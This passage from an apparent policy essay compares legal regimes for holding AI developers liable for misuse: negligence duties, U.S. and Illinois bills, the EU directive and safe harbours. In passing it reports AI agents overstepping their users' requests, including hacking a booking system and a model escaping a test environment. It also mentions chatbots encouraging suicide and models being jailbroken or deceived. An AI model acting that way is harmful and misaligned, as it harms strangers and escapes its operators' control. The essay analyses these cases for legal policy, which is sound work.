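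Ramakrishnan accepts that existing negligence law has a serious gap, which he calls the "remedial black-hole problem". In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court denied recovery, because people generally owe strangers no duty to avoid causing them purely financial loss. Under the same rule, a developer that carelessly releases a sales agent would owe nothing to a consumer whom the agent defrauds. In a similar complaint to Bloomberg, Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

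Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He rejects a broader duty not to enable fraud, because it would expose to liability anyone who taught programming to a young person who later became a fraudster.

He gives several reasons why courts could accept the narrower duty. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour. Courts have created new claims before, including those for invasion of privacy, when the law no longer matched what most people thought right. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known of the risk. He argues that a developer is more closely connected to its agent than a bank is to an employee,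 because the developer made the agent.

How much this duty helps victims of misuse depends on whether the model or the user carries out the crime. If the subscriber tells an agent to break into the retail chain and it does, the duty would seem to apply, because the agent's conduct would be a crime if a human did it. If the model only teaches the subscriber how to break in, the developer is in the same position as the programming teacher. The duty would therefore cover more misuse as criminals hand more of the work to agents.

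### Getting to a jury without inside evidence

His second proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. A plaintiff who has no evidence of carelessness ordinarily loses before a jury considers the case. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, evidence that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough to get the case to a jury and to let the jury find the developer careless. The developer could still persuade the jury otherwise. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

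The rule extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes. Ramakrishnan would apply the rule when a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, or when it confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him and the user then kills her.

He argues that even when plaintiffs could find evidence of carelessness, the cost of finding it may lower their settlements or deter them from suing. They may also lack an expert to explain the evidence. Former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the independent testing organisations, and some probably still hold shares in those developers. The testers also depend on the developers' goodwill for access to the models.

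Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. Under the first definition, an agent that broke into the retail chain at the subscriber's request would arguably have malfunctioned. But if the subscriber had convinced the agent that the chain had hired him to test its defences, the chain would need ordinary evidence of the developer's carelessness, because a person fooled in that way would probably not be committing a crime. The rule would therefore help least against the criminals who are best at deceiving models.

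### What makes a model defective

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill, would create a federal product liability law for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill covers nearly any software that uses computation to make or help make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and it treats that software as a product.

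Section 101 would make a developer liable if the plaintiff proves any of four things, and that it was a proximate cause of the harm:

- the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system
- the developer failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings
- the system did not live up to an express promise by the developer
- the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner"

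In a design claim, the plaintiff must normally identify a reasonable alternative design, a change that would have reduced the foreseeable risks and without which the system was not reasonably safe. The retail chain might argue that the agent should have required proof of permission before attacking any network. The developer might reply that checking permission would be expensive and would drive away honest security testers. The court would then make much the same comparison as under the Hand formula.

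The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, testing, fine-tuning and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that nobody designed its model's ability to hack.

A plaintiff would not need to show an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define that term. A court could also infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from other causes. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. Breaking an applicable safety law would make the system defective as to the risks that the law addresses, while obeying one would help the developer but would not rule out a defect.

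The fourth claim is strict, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the plaintiff must still prove a defect, and the bill does not define what makes a system defective for this purpose. Its wording echoes the American Law Institute's restatement of 1965, which treated a product as unreasonably dangerous if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Consumers probably have no expectations about how long a model should resist a determined hacker.

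The reference to foreseeable misuse would prevent a developer from avoiding liability merely because the subscriber misused the model, since developers know that some people will try to hack with it. But a kitchen knife isn't defective just because stabbings are foreseeable, and the chain would still have to show that something was wrong with this model, such as a missing safeguard that it should have had.

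The U.S. Senate bill counts financial injury as harm, which would remove the obstacle that Ramakrishnan identifies. However, it allows suits by attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The retail chain is a company, so it might have no claim of its own, even though the bill's headings and findings refer to harm to businesses.

### When the product is a service

The objection that a model may not be a product would matter less if a legislature declared it one, as the AI LEAD Act would. But some product rules would still fit poorly. A defect must exist at the time of sale or distribution, whereas a developer that hosts a model keeps changing it and monitoring its customers. Ramakrishnan worries that product liability concentrates on the finished product and neglects the developer's procedures. If the developer ignored three alarms about the subscriber's account, that would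 be the chain's best evidence, but it would fit a negligence claim better because it has little to do with the model's design.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, another model bill for the states, handles hosted models better. It treats a frontier model as a product even when the developer provides it as a service. A court would apply the state's existing tests for a defect and also consider how the developer controlled access, monitored use and responded to incidents, so the ignored alarms could count. It would also consider whether the safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaks, and whether the people who tested the model had enough independence, time and access. Following the state of the art would not be a complete defence, which is close to the principle of *The T.J. Hooper*.

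The institute's bill also deals with evidence that only the developer holds. Developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could draw conclusions against it on the points those records would have covered.

The bill's scope is narrower than the AI LEAD Act's but much wider than the ARCH Act's. It keeps the ARCH Act's two-area test for a frontier model, but the model need only be capable of causing death, substantial injury, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. Plaintiffs don't have to show 100 deaths before they can sue. The bill doesn't define harm, however, so a state's limits on claims for financial loss would presumably remain, and the chain might recover little even if it proved that the model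 was defective.

### Congress in the autumn of 2026

The White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Members of Congress who also support liability have proposed different standards.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Hawley and Chris Murphy, would create a negligence rule with criminal penalties. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and set separate tests for operators and developers, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and had failed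 to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

Any developer of a leading model knows that the model can hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Courts would again have to make the Hand comparison, but developers could now go to prison, and that risk could make them far more cautious than the cost of safeguards justifies.

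For the retail chain, the bill might matter most in a civil suit. The existing hacking law lets a business sue an intruder for the cost of repairing its systems and for revenue lost while they were down, but it bars suits for the negligent design of software. A bill that makes developers pay for missing safeguards would have to lift that bar for AI agents. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges borrow from the hacking law to protect companies whose databases an agent enters, and such a bill would do part of this by statute.

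Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as draft legislation on 7 October, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu describes its subject as harm caused by developers' agents. If it covers agents that act on a criminal's orders, the retail chain would have a much stronger case under it than under the Hawley-Murphy bill, because the chain would not have to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Also on 7 October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

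The duty of care that Senate negotiators discussed in September was also part of a draft, and its effect on misuse would depend on whom it protected and who could enforce it. An earlier Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains. But according to a law firm's summary that Ramakrishnan quotes, the developer's duty would be to prevent harm "to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it through its rules. A duty worded that way would not protect the retail chain, which never used the model.

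### The European Union's product liability law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software as a product. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on a customer's device or through the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

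A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning after release and any cybersecurity requirements related to safety. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

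According to the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of attention or the behaviour of a child. Deliberate crime does not fit that description well. But if a product is defective and a third party's act contributes to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in a product. A court could perhaps treat model safeguards that are too easy to defeat as the same kind of weakness.

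The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a victim has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it if the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

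None of this would help the retail chain, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The directive excludes purely financial loss, data used for professional purposes, and property used exclusively for professional purposes. It therefore doesn't cover most AI-assisted fraud and hacking of businesses, and neither does the ARCH Act.

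A second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, could have helped such victims. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those by companies, for any kind of loss that national law recognised. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances they would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output, so the victim would not have had to explain how the system worked. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European retail chain would therefore have to rely mainly on its member state's negligence law.

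## The case for holding the user responsible

Strict liability and negligence would both make developers pay for at least some misuse, while a third position leaves nearly all of the cost with the user. In the retail-chain case, the subscriber chose the target and gave the instructions, while the developer sold him the same service it sold to everyone else. In a real case from January 2025, a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Fortune (2025) asked what responsibility AI companies should bear for uses like this. Defenders of user liability would say none, unless the company did something worse than offer a general-purpose chatbot.

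### A tool with countless lawful uses

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024), in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, compares AI models to electric motors. The same motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor manufacturers had to pay whenever someone used a motor to do harm, he argues, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. That might prevent some bombs, but people would also lose blenders and dialysis machines. Ng calls the motor a technology and the blender an application, and wants the law to regulate applications. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. In a statement to the U.S. Senate, Ng added that lawmakers can decide what they want from a particular application, such as a medical device, and regulate it accordingly.

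Before legislators softened California's SB 1047, Ng objected that no developer could ensure that nobody would ever use its model to cause $500 million of damage, because people can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model and jailbreak a hosted one. This is a good objection to a rule that makes developers pay for harm however careful they were. It is weaker against a negligence standard, which requires only the precautions that are worth their cost.

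Ng's comparison with motors works best for a developer that only supplies the model and leaves others to decide what to build with it. A motor manufacturer doesn't see what its customers do with the motors, whereas a developer that hosts its model receives every request and can close an account. A chatbot subscription is arguably an application in Ng's own sense, since the company has already turned the model into a product.

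### Enforcing existing law

Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster writes the e-mails himself or has a model write them. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, builds ten principles on this point. The firm argues that regulating harm is more direct than regulating development, and that prosecuting fraudsters prevents more fraud than requiring everyone who builds a tool that could be used for fraud to assess how others might misuse it.

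The firm acknowledges its financial interest. It says its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it would lose money if unsafe practices caused a public backlash against AI. But it would also gain if the companies it invests in never had to pay for misuse. The law can use both approaches, since a state can prosecute a burglar and still hold a hotel liable for carelessly giving him a guest's key.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended something similar to Congress in March. States would keep their general laws against fraud, but could not penalize developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* notes that this could lead to a liability shield like the one gun manufacturers have. The recommendation doesn't specify whether "penalize"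 covers only fines or also damages that a state court awards to a victim. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the framework is not binding and leaves open whether Congress would act where states could not. Six months later, Bessent told Congress that creators should be liable for what they build, which is hard to reconcile with a broad shield.

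Texas has enacted a narrower protection. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI but does not hold a defendant liable when another person uses the defendant's system in one of those ways, according to Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*. The protection seems to apply only to claims under that law, so it probably would not stop the retail chain from suing for negligence.

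### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study liability often recommend placing it on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, so that this party takes the precaution and nobody wastes money on a more expensive one. Both sides of the dispute claim that this test supports them.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Principles for product liability with application to AI* argues for holding the malicious user responsible, because he can prevent the harm effortlessly by doing nothing. The developer has to design safeguards in advance against an intelligent opponent who can study them and adapt.

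*AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations*, a Regulatory Review article by Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute, applies the test to finance. If a stockbroker uses a general-purpose model, the broker's compliance staff can prevent violations more cheaply than the developer can. Solowey thinks the same is usually true of an individual investor, because paying a lawyer to check one planned trade costs less than designing a model that guards against every possible violation of securities law.

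Solowey opposed the FAIRR Act, a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable when users broke securities laws with their tools, unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps. Private fraud suits under the main securities statute require an intent to deceive, but the bill would have treated the provider as having whatever state of mind the law required. Solowey also warned that plaintiffs and regulators would pursue the provider whenever they could, because it has more money than the user. He conceded that a rule naming one clearly liable party would make cases cheaper to decide, but thought the poor incentives would outweigh the saving.

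His examples are persuasive because the broker and the investor want to obey the law, so a lawyer's advice is useful to them. Such advice would not have stopped the subscriber who broke into the retail chain, since he already knew that hacking was illegal.

The Institute for Law & AI uses the test against developers, arguing that they and some deployers have the most control over whether powerful systems reach the wrong hands. It would make them strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure, among other malicious harms. The user knows what he intends to do, but only the developer can change the model, the monitoring or the rules for opening an account.

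a16z accepts that this has "intuitive appeal" but thinks the developer's precautions would cost too much. It describes an application that refuses to produce illegal content by default but can still produce it after repeated manipulative prompts. To bring the risk close to zero, the provider might have to make users fill in structured prompts, refuse whole categories of questions or give only generic answers. Honest users would then pay for precautions aimed at a few dishonest ones.

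A negligence rule already takes that cost into account and does not require the developer to bring the risk close to zero. The subscriber could have avoided the break-in at no cost, but he was never going to, so screening is still worthwhile if it saves more than it costs. The forum argument about adaptable criminals is also weaker for a hosted model, because its developer can adapt too.

Sometimes the victim is the least-cost avoider. A retail chain can update its software and train its staff. If it carelessly left a known flaw open, a court could reduce the damages it recovers or, in some states, award none.

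### Presuming that the user is liable

a16z proposes a "rebuttable presumption of user liability" for outputs that a user prompted. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that a court must draw unless someone shows that it is wrong. Courts would start from the position that the user is responsible for what he asked the model to do. A plaintiff could overcome this in cases where the responsibility clearly lies with the developer. The firm's example is a developer that intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing, whatever the user does or wants. It adds that the presumption would let developers keep publishing open-source models.

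Much of the presumption's effect would come at the start of a lawsuit. In an American civil case, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before either side has gathered evidence. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a remedy. If the case survives, the plaintiff can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which can be expensive for both sides. a16z expects the presumption to let developers win many cases at the first stage. It argues that this matters most to startups, many of which don't employ a lawyer.

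The retail chain would have to allege that a subscriber used the model to break in. That fact would trigger the presumption, and the chain would then need other facts to overcome it. The facts most likely to help, such as how the developer responded to warnings about the account, are in the developer's records, which the chain can't see unless its case survives early dismissal. Early dismissal would therefore remove weak suits, but also some strong ones whose evidence the developer holds. The firm also suggests leaving enforcement to public officials, who may be able to investigate before they sue, but then an attorney general with other priorities would decide whether to act on the chain's loss.

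A presumption based on prompting also works badly when an agent chooses the unlawful method itself. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. He prompted the agent, but as far as the account shows, he never asked it to hack anything. The argument that users are to blame because they choose the wrongdoing is hard to apply to him.

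### Liability for words

Some opponents of developer liability also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, including through damages awarded by courts. a16z says that AI outputs are probably protected and that liability must not give companies strong reasons to censor them. The excessive refusals that Ramakrishnan expects from strict liability would be a form of such censorship.

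Developers have already raised a free-speech defence in court. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes the suit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge declined to accept that argument in May 2025. OpenAI also pleaded the First Amendment after the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued over his suicide, and xAI told a Colorado court that the outputs of its chatbot Grok are protected speech. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* opposes the AI LEAD Act but calls the protection legally ambiguous.

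Stanger and Schneier reply that rights belong to human beings, who must answer for the machines they build. They also see a pattern of companies claiming a chatbot's words as speech while denying responsibility for them. When Grok praised Hitler, for example, xAI blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. Their point about rights doesn't fully answer Character.AI, whose argument was about the rights of its human users.

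A better reply is that speakers can still be liable for what they say. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts a telephone company, which is not liable for what callers say, with a newspaper, which is liable if it prints something defamatory. A developer doesn't read each answer as an editor would, but its model generates the words, whereas a telephone company only carries them. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and called them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". German courts don't apply the First Amendment, but the reasoning shows how a company that claims its model's words as its own can become responsible for them. *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025) proposes that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable.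 This test would preserve most of the protection for lawful speech, because humans have that protection too.

In the retail-chain case, the strength of the speech argument depends on what the model did. If it only explained how hackers find weaknesses, as a textbook might, the developer would have a serious free-speech defence. If it ran the attack itself, the chain would be suing over an intrusion, not speech. The argument would also be weak against a claim that the developer ignored warnings about the subscriber's account.

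### The other $49.98 million

If only the subscriber is liable, the chain recovers at most $20,000, which is four cents for every $100 it lost and probably less than its legal fees.

The threat of damages would hardly deter the subscriber either. Suppose he expected to make $200,000 from the break-in and thought he had a one-in-ten chance of being caught. He can't pay more than $20,000 from his savings, so he would expect to lose $2,000 on average, even if a court awarded more.

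In an essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball explores another way to spread such losses. AI companies and their business customers would agree in advance who pays for what, with AI systems negotiating the terms, and in return the companies would be shielded from tort claims. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders. But the chain never had a chance to negotiate, and a subscriber planning a break-in has no reason to ask for generous terms for his victim.

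In a comment on the Hyperdimensional essay, a reader whom another commenter calls Cullen objected that if a careless developer does not pay an injured stranger, the stranger bears the loss, and that this is as much a policy choice as making the developer pay. He argued that it leaves the loss with the party who is less to blame and could have done less to make the product safe. Another commenter thought that developers should not be "totally off the hook" for misuse, especially when the user is judgment-proof. Ball replied that contracts can cover some harms to third parties and that the others are probably relatively rare, apart from catastrophes, which he would handle separately. He may be right about AI harms overall, but the victims of AI-assisted fraud and hacking are nearly always strangers to the developer.

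Defenders of user liability can answer that damages are the wrong tool for stopping criminals. Prison deters people who have no money to lose, and hacking and fraud already carry prison sentences. This is a good answer on deterrence if the police can find the offender and he is alive and within reach, but the Las Vegas bomber died at the scene. Sending the subscriber to prison also wouldn't compensate the chain, because he can't repay money he doesn't have.

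They also want to make punishment more likely. a16z would give state and federal agencies more money, staff and technical expertise, and warns that without them liability rules become "paper tigers". The White House asked Congress to strengthen law enforcement against AI-enabled impersonation scams and fraud. Better enforcement would help fraud victims whether or not the attacker used a model. But taxpayers would pay for it, and a developer who could have prevented the crime with a cheap safeguard would still have little financial reason to add one.

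Finally, most defenders would make exceptions for developers at fault, but how much those exceptions help victims depends largely on what counts as fault. Texas's *Business and Commerce Code* bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Under an exception worded like that, the developer could ignore every warning about the subscriber's account and still owe the retail chain nothing, because it never wanted anyone to be hacked. If carelessness were enough, the chain could sue much as it can now, and the presumption would mainly affect how much it had to show at the start.

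## The case for protecting developers who meet set conditions

Another group of proposals would give developers some protection from lawsuits, known as a safe harbour, if they publish their safety plans, follow a recognised standard or pass an outside audit. Developers that do none of these would remain exposed to ordinary tort law. Supporters want precautions in place before any harm occurs, and they want developers to know in advance what they must do. Under negligence law, a jury decides that afterwards.

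How much the developer gains depends on the kind of protection. Suppose the developer in the retail-chain case met all the conditions but carelessly left out a safeguard that would have stopped the break-in. Full immunity would end the chain's suit once the developer showed it had complied. Under a cap on damages of, say, $10 million, the chain would win but recover only a fifth of its $50 million. A time limit would bar late claims. It is harshest on victims when it runs from the model's release rather than from the day they discover the harm, because a company may not notice for years that hackers have been in its systems.

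A fourth kind of protection is a presumption of reasonable care, under which the court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption may change little unless the statute also required stronger proof than usual or let judges dismiss more cases early.

### Illinois SB 3444

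The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026 as SB 3444, offered full immunity for the largest harms. It covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model had "caused or materially enabled". The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

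SB 3444 defined a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations or whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. California's SB 1047 had mainly covered models that passed both thresholds. A wider definition in SB 1047 would have put more companies under a duty, whereas in SB 3444 it protected more of them.

To gain immunity, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release. Immunity would not have covered harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that was merely careless would have kept its immunity.

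Several details made the conditions easier to meet:

- The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a model that it deployed itself, but the developer only had to follow the protocol "prior to the release", so neglecting the monitoring afterwards would not clearly have cost it the immunity.
- A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.
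- It could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information.
- Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework counted as compliance in Illinois.

The last provision weakens the case for the bargain. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so some of them could arguably have gained immunity in Illinois without taking any new precautions.

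SB 3444 would have let the retail chain sue for negligence, because its loss was far too small for the immunity to apply, but the families of people killed with a biological weapon could not have sued an equally careless developer. The ARCH Act does the reverse and makes developers strictly liable for harms on a similar scale. A claim for $1 billion would not bankrupt the leading developers. In May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. This weakens one possible defense of the Illinois approach, that victims would lose little compensation through immunity because a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway.

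OpenAI supported the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual test for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that a victim would find intent very hard to prove. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

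A month later, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbour for an endorsement.

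That explanation seems inconsistent with the bill's text. SB 3444 did not require any developer to publish anything. The protocol and the report were only conditions for immunity, so without the safe harbour the bill would have contained almost nothing to support. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

The bill never came to a vote. After three deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which the governor signed in July, according to Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026). SB 315 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo outside audits, without offering them anything in return. McDermott's *Illinois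 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that state officials enforce it and that it gives victims no right to sue.

### Professionals and the RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, proposes a narrower form of conditional protection. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced it in June 2025, and it was still in committee a year later, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. The bill would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use them to serve clients.

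The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both up to date. The model card describes the model's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards. The specification includes the system prompt and any guiding document the developer used in training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to warn professionals about known ways the product fails. It would lose the immunity if it engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct.

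These conditions are stricter than those in SB 3444, and some continue after release. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline and the delay caused harm, it would lose immunity for that harm.

The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), argues that professionals must still check what the product tells them and stand behind their own advice. That division is reasonable when the professional was careless, because a patient given an obviously wrong dose from a model can sue the doctor who passed it on. But if no careful doctor would have spotted the error, the doctor was not negligent, and the patient may recover nothing even though the developer should have caught it. The bill's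 definition of an error expressly includes false outputs that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm.

The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the retail-chain case, because a subscriber who breaks into a company's computers is not serving a client. The act applies to misuse only when the user is a careless professional.

### Ball's licensed certifiers

Dean Ball has proposed several bargains that would also cover misuse by criminals. His Hyperdimensional essay suggesting contracts negotiated by AI systems also describes two more conventional compromises. In the first, developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. The regulator could be a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration or a private body like FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. In the second, an industry or public body could publish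 best practices, and developers that followed them would be protected from lawsuits. Ball sees an advantage for innovation in the second arrangement, because a startup with a better idea could ignore the best practices and risk being sued.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a third version. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, submit to a yearly audit, and gain immunity from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. Developers that stayed out would remain under existing law. A developer would lose the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body it chose found that it was no longer complying.

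The immunity would not cover the developer's own use of its models. Ball wrote that OpenAI "could and likely should" be liable if one of its models escaped from a test environment and began defrauding strangers. Ball's safe harbour would therefore not have protected a developer from claims over an escape like the one in July 2026.

Ball's case for protecting developers from misuse claims begins with a parable in which humans are still basically apes and someone finds a spring whose water gives anyone who drinks it full human intelligence. Ball asks whether the finder, if he sells the water, should be liable for everything anyone ever does with intelligence. He thinks nobody would sell it on those terms. Like Ng's objection to the early version of SB 1047, the parable is more persuasive against strict liability than against negligence.

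Ball's second, more practical argument is that without a new system, judges and jurors with no expertise would write the first standards for AI development, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. He fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months while it competes with China.

The danger of letting certifiers compete is that developers would prefer the most lenient one. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end immunity for every developer it had certified. This would give developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. But the commission might hesitate to use the penalty, because it would also expose careful companies to liability.

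Ball would accept weaker protection. The immunity could stop at $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that level, the developer could have either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. A presumption could also replace the immunity altogether, though he expects some companies would then decline to take part.

*Liability for misuse of models*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts the market for certifiers but proposes that they risk their own money. Each certifier would have to set aside capital, which it could lose if it did its job badly and which could help compensate victims when the person who misused the model can't pay. Developers would have to carry insurance, and certifiers would have to publish their testing methods and results. The response would also lower Ball's $500 million limit to two or three times $23.8 million, its figure for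 the median award among American verdicts above $10 million. The retail chain could sue over its $50 million loss if the limit were two times that figure ($47.6 million), but not if it were three times ($71.4 million).

Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems, according to Transformer. Before a state grants anyone immunity based on such assessments, the pilot could show whether these organisations can carry them out.

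### Whether compliance shows care

A published plan is weak evidence of care unless someone judges whether the plan is good, as a court could have done under SB 1047. SB 3444 required the plan to cover certain topics, but a developer could have met that requirement with low standards. If the plan left out a safeguard that was worth its cost, the developer would still have been immune despite being careless.

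An audit improves on this only if the auditor can criticise the plan. Under SB 315, auditors check whether a company complies with its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Ball's certifiers would apply their own standards, which is an advantage of his proposal. He admits that some of their staff would probably come from the frontier developers and might still have a financial interest in them. He suggests requiring such staff to sell those interests, keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience.

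Cullen, who debated Ball in the comments on Ball's essay, objected to calling industry standards a compromise. Today a jury can reject an industry's usual practice as inadequate, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*. A safe harbour would take that decision away from the jury and give it to companies that save money when the standard is low. Cullen preferred Ball's alternative, in which the government oversees the private bodies.

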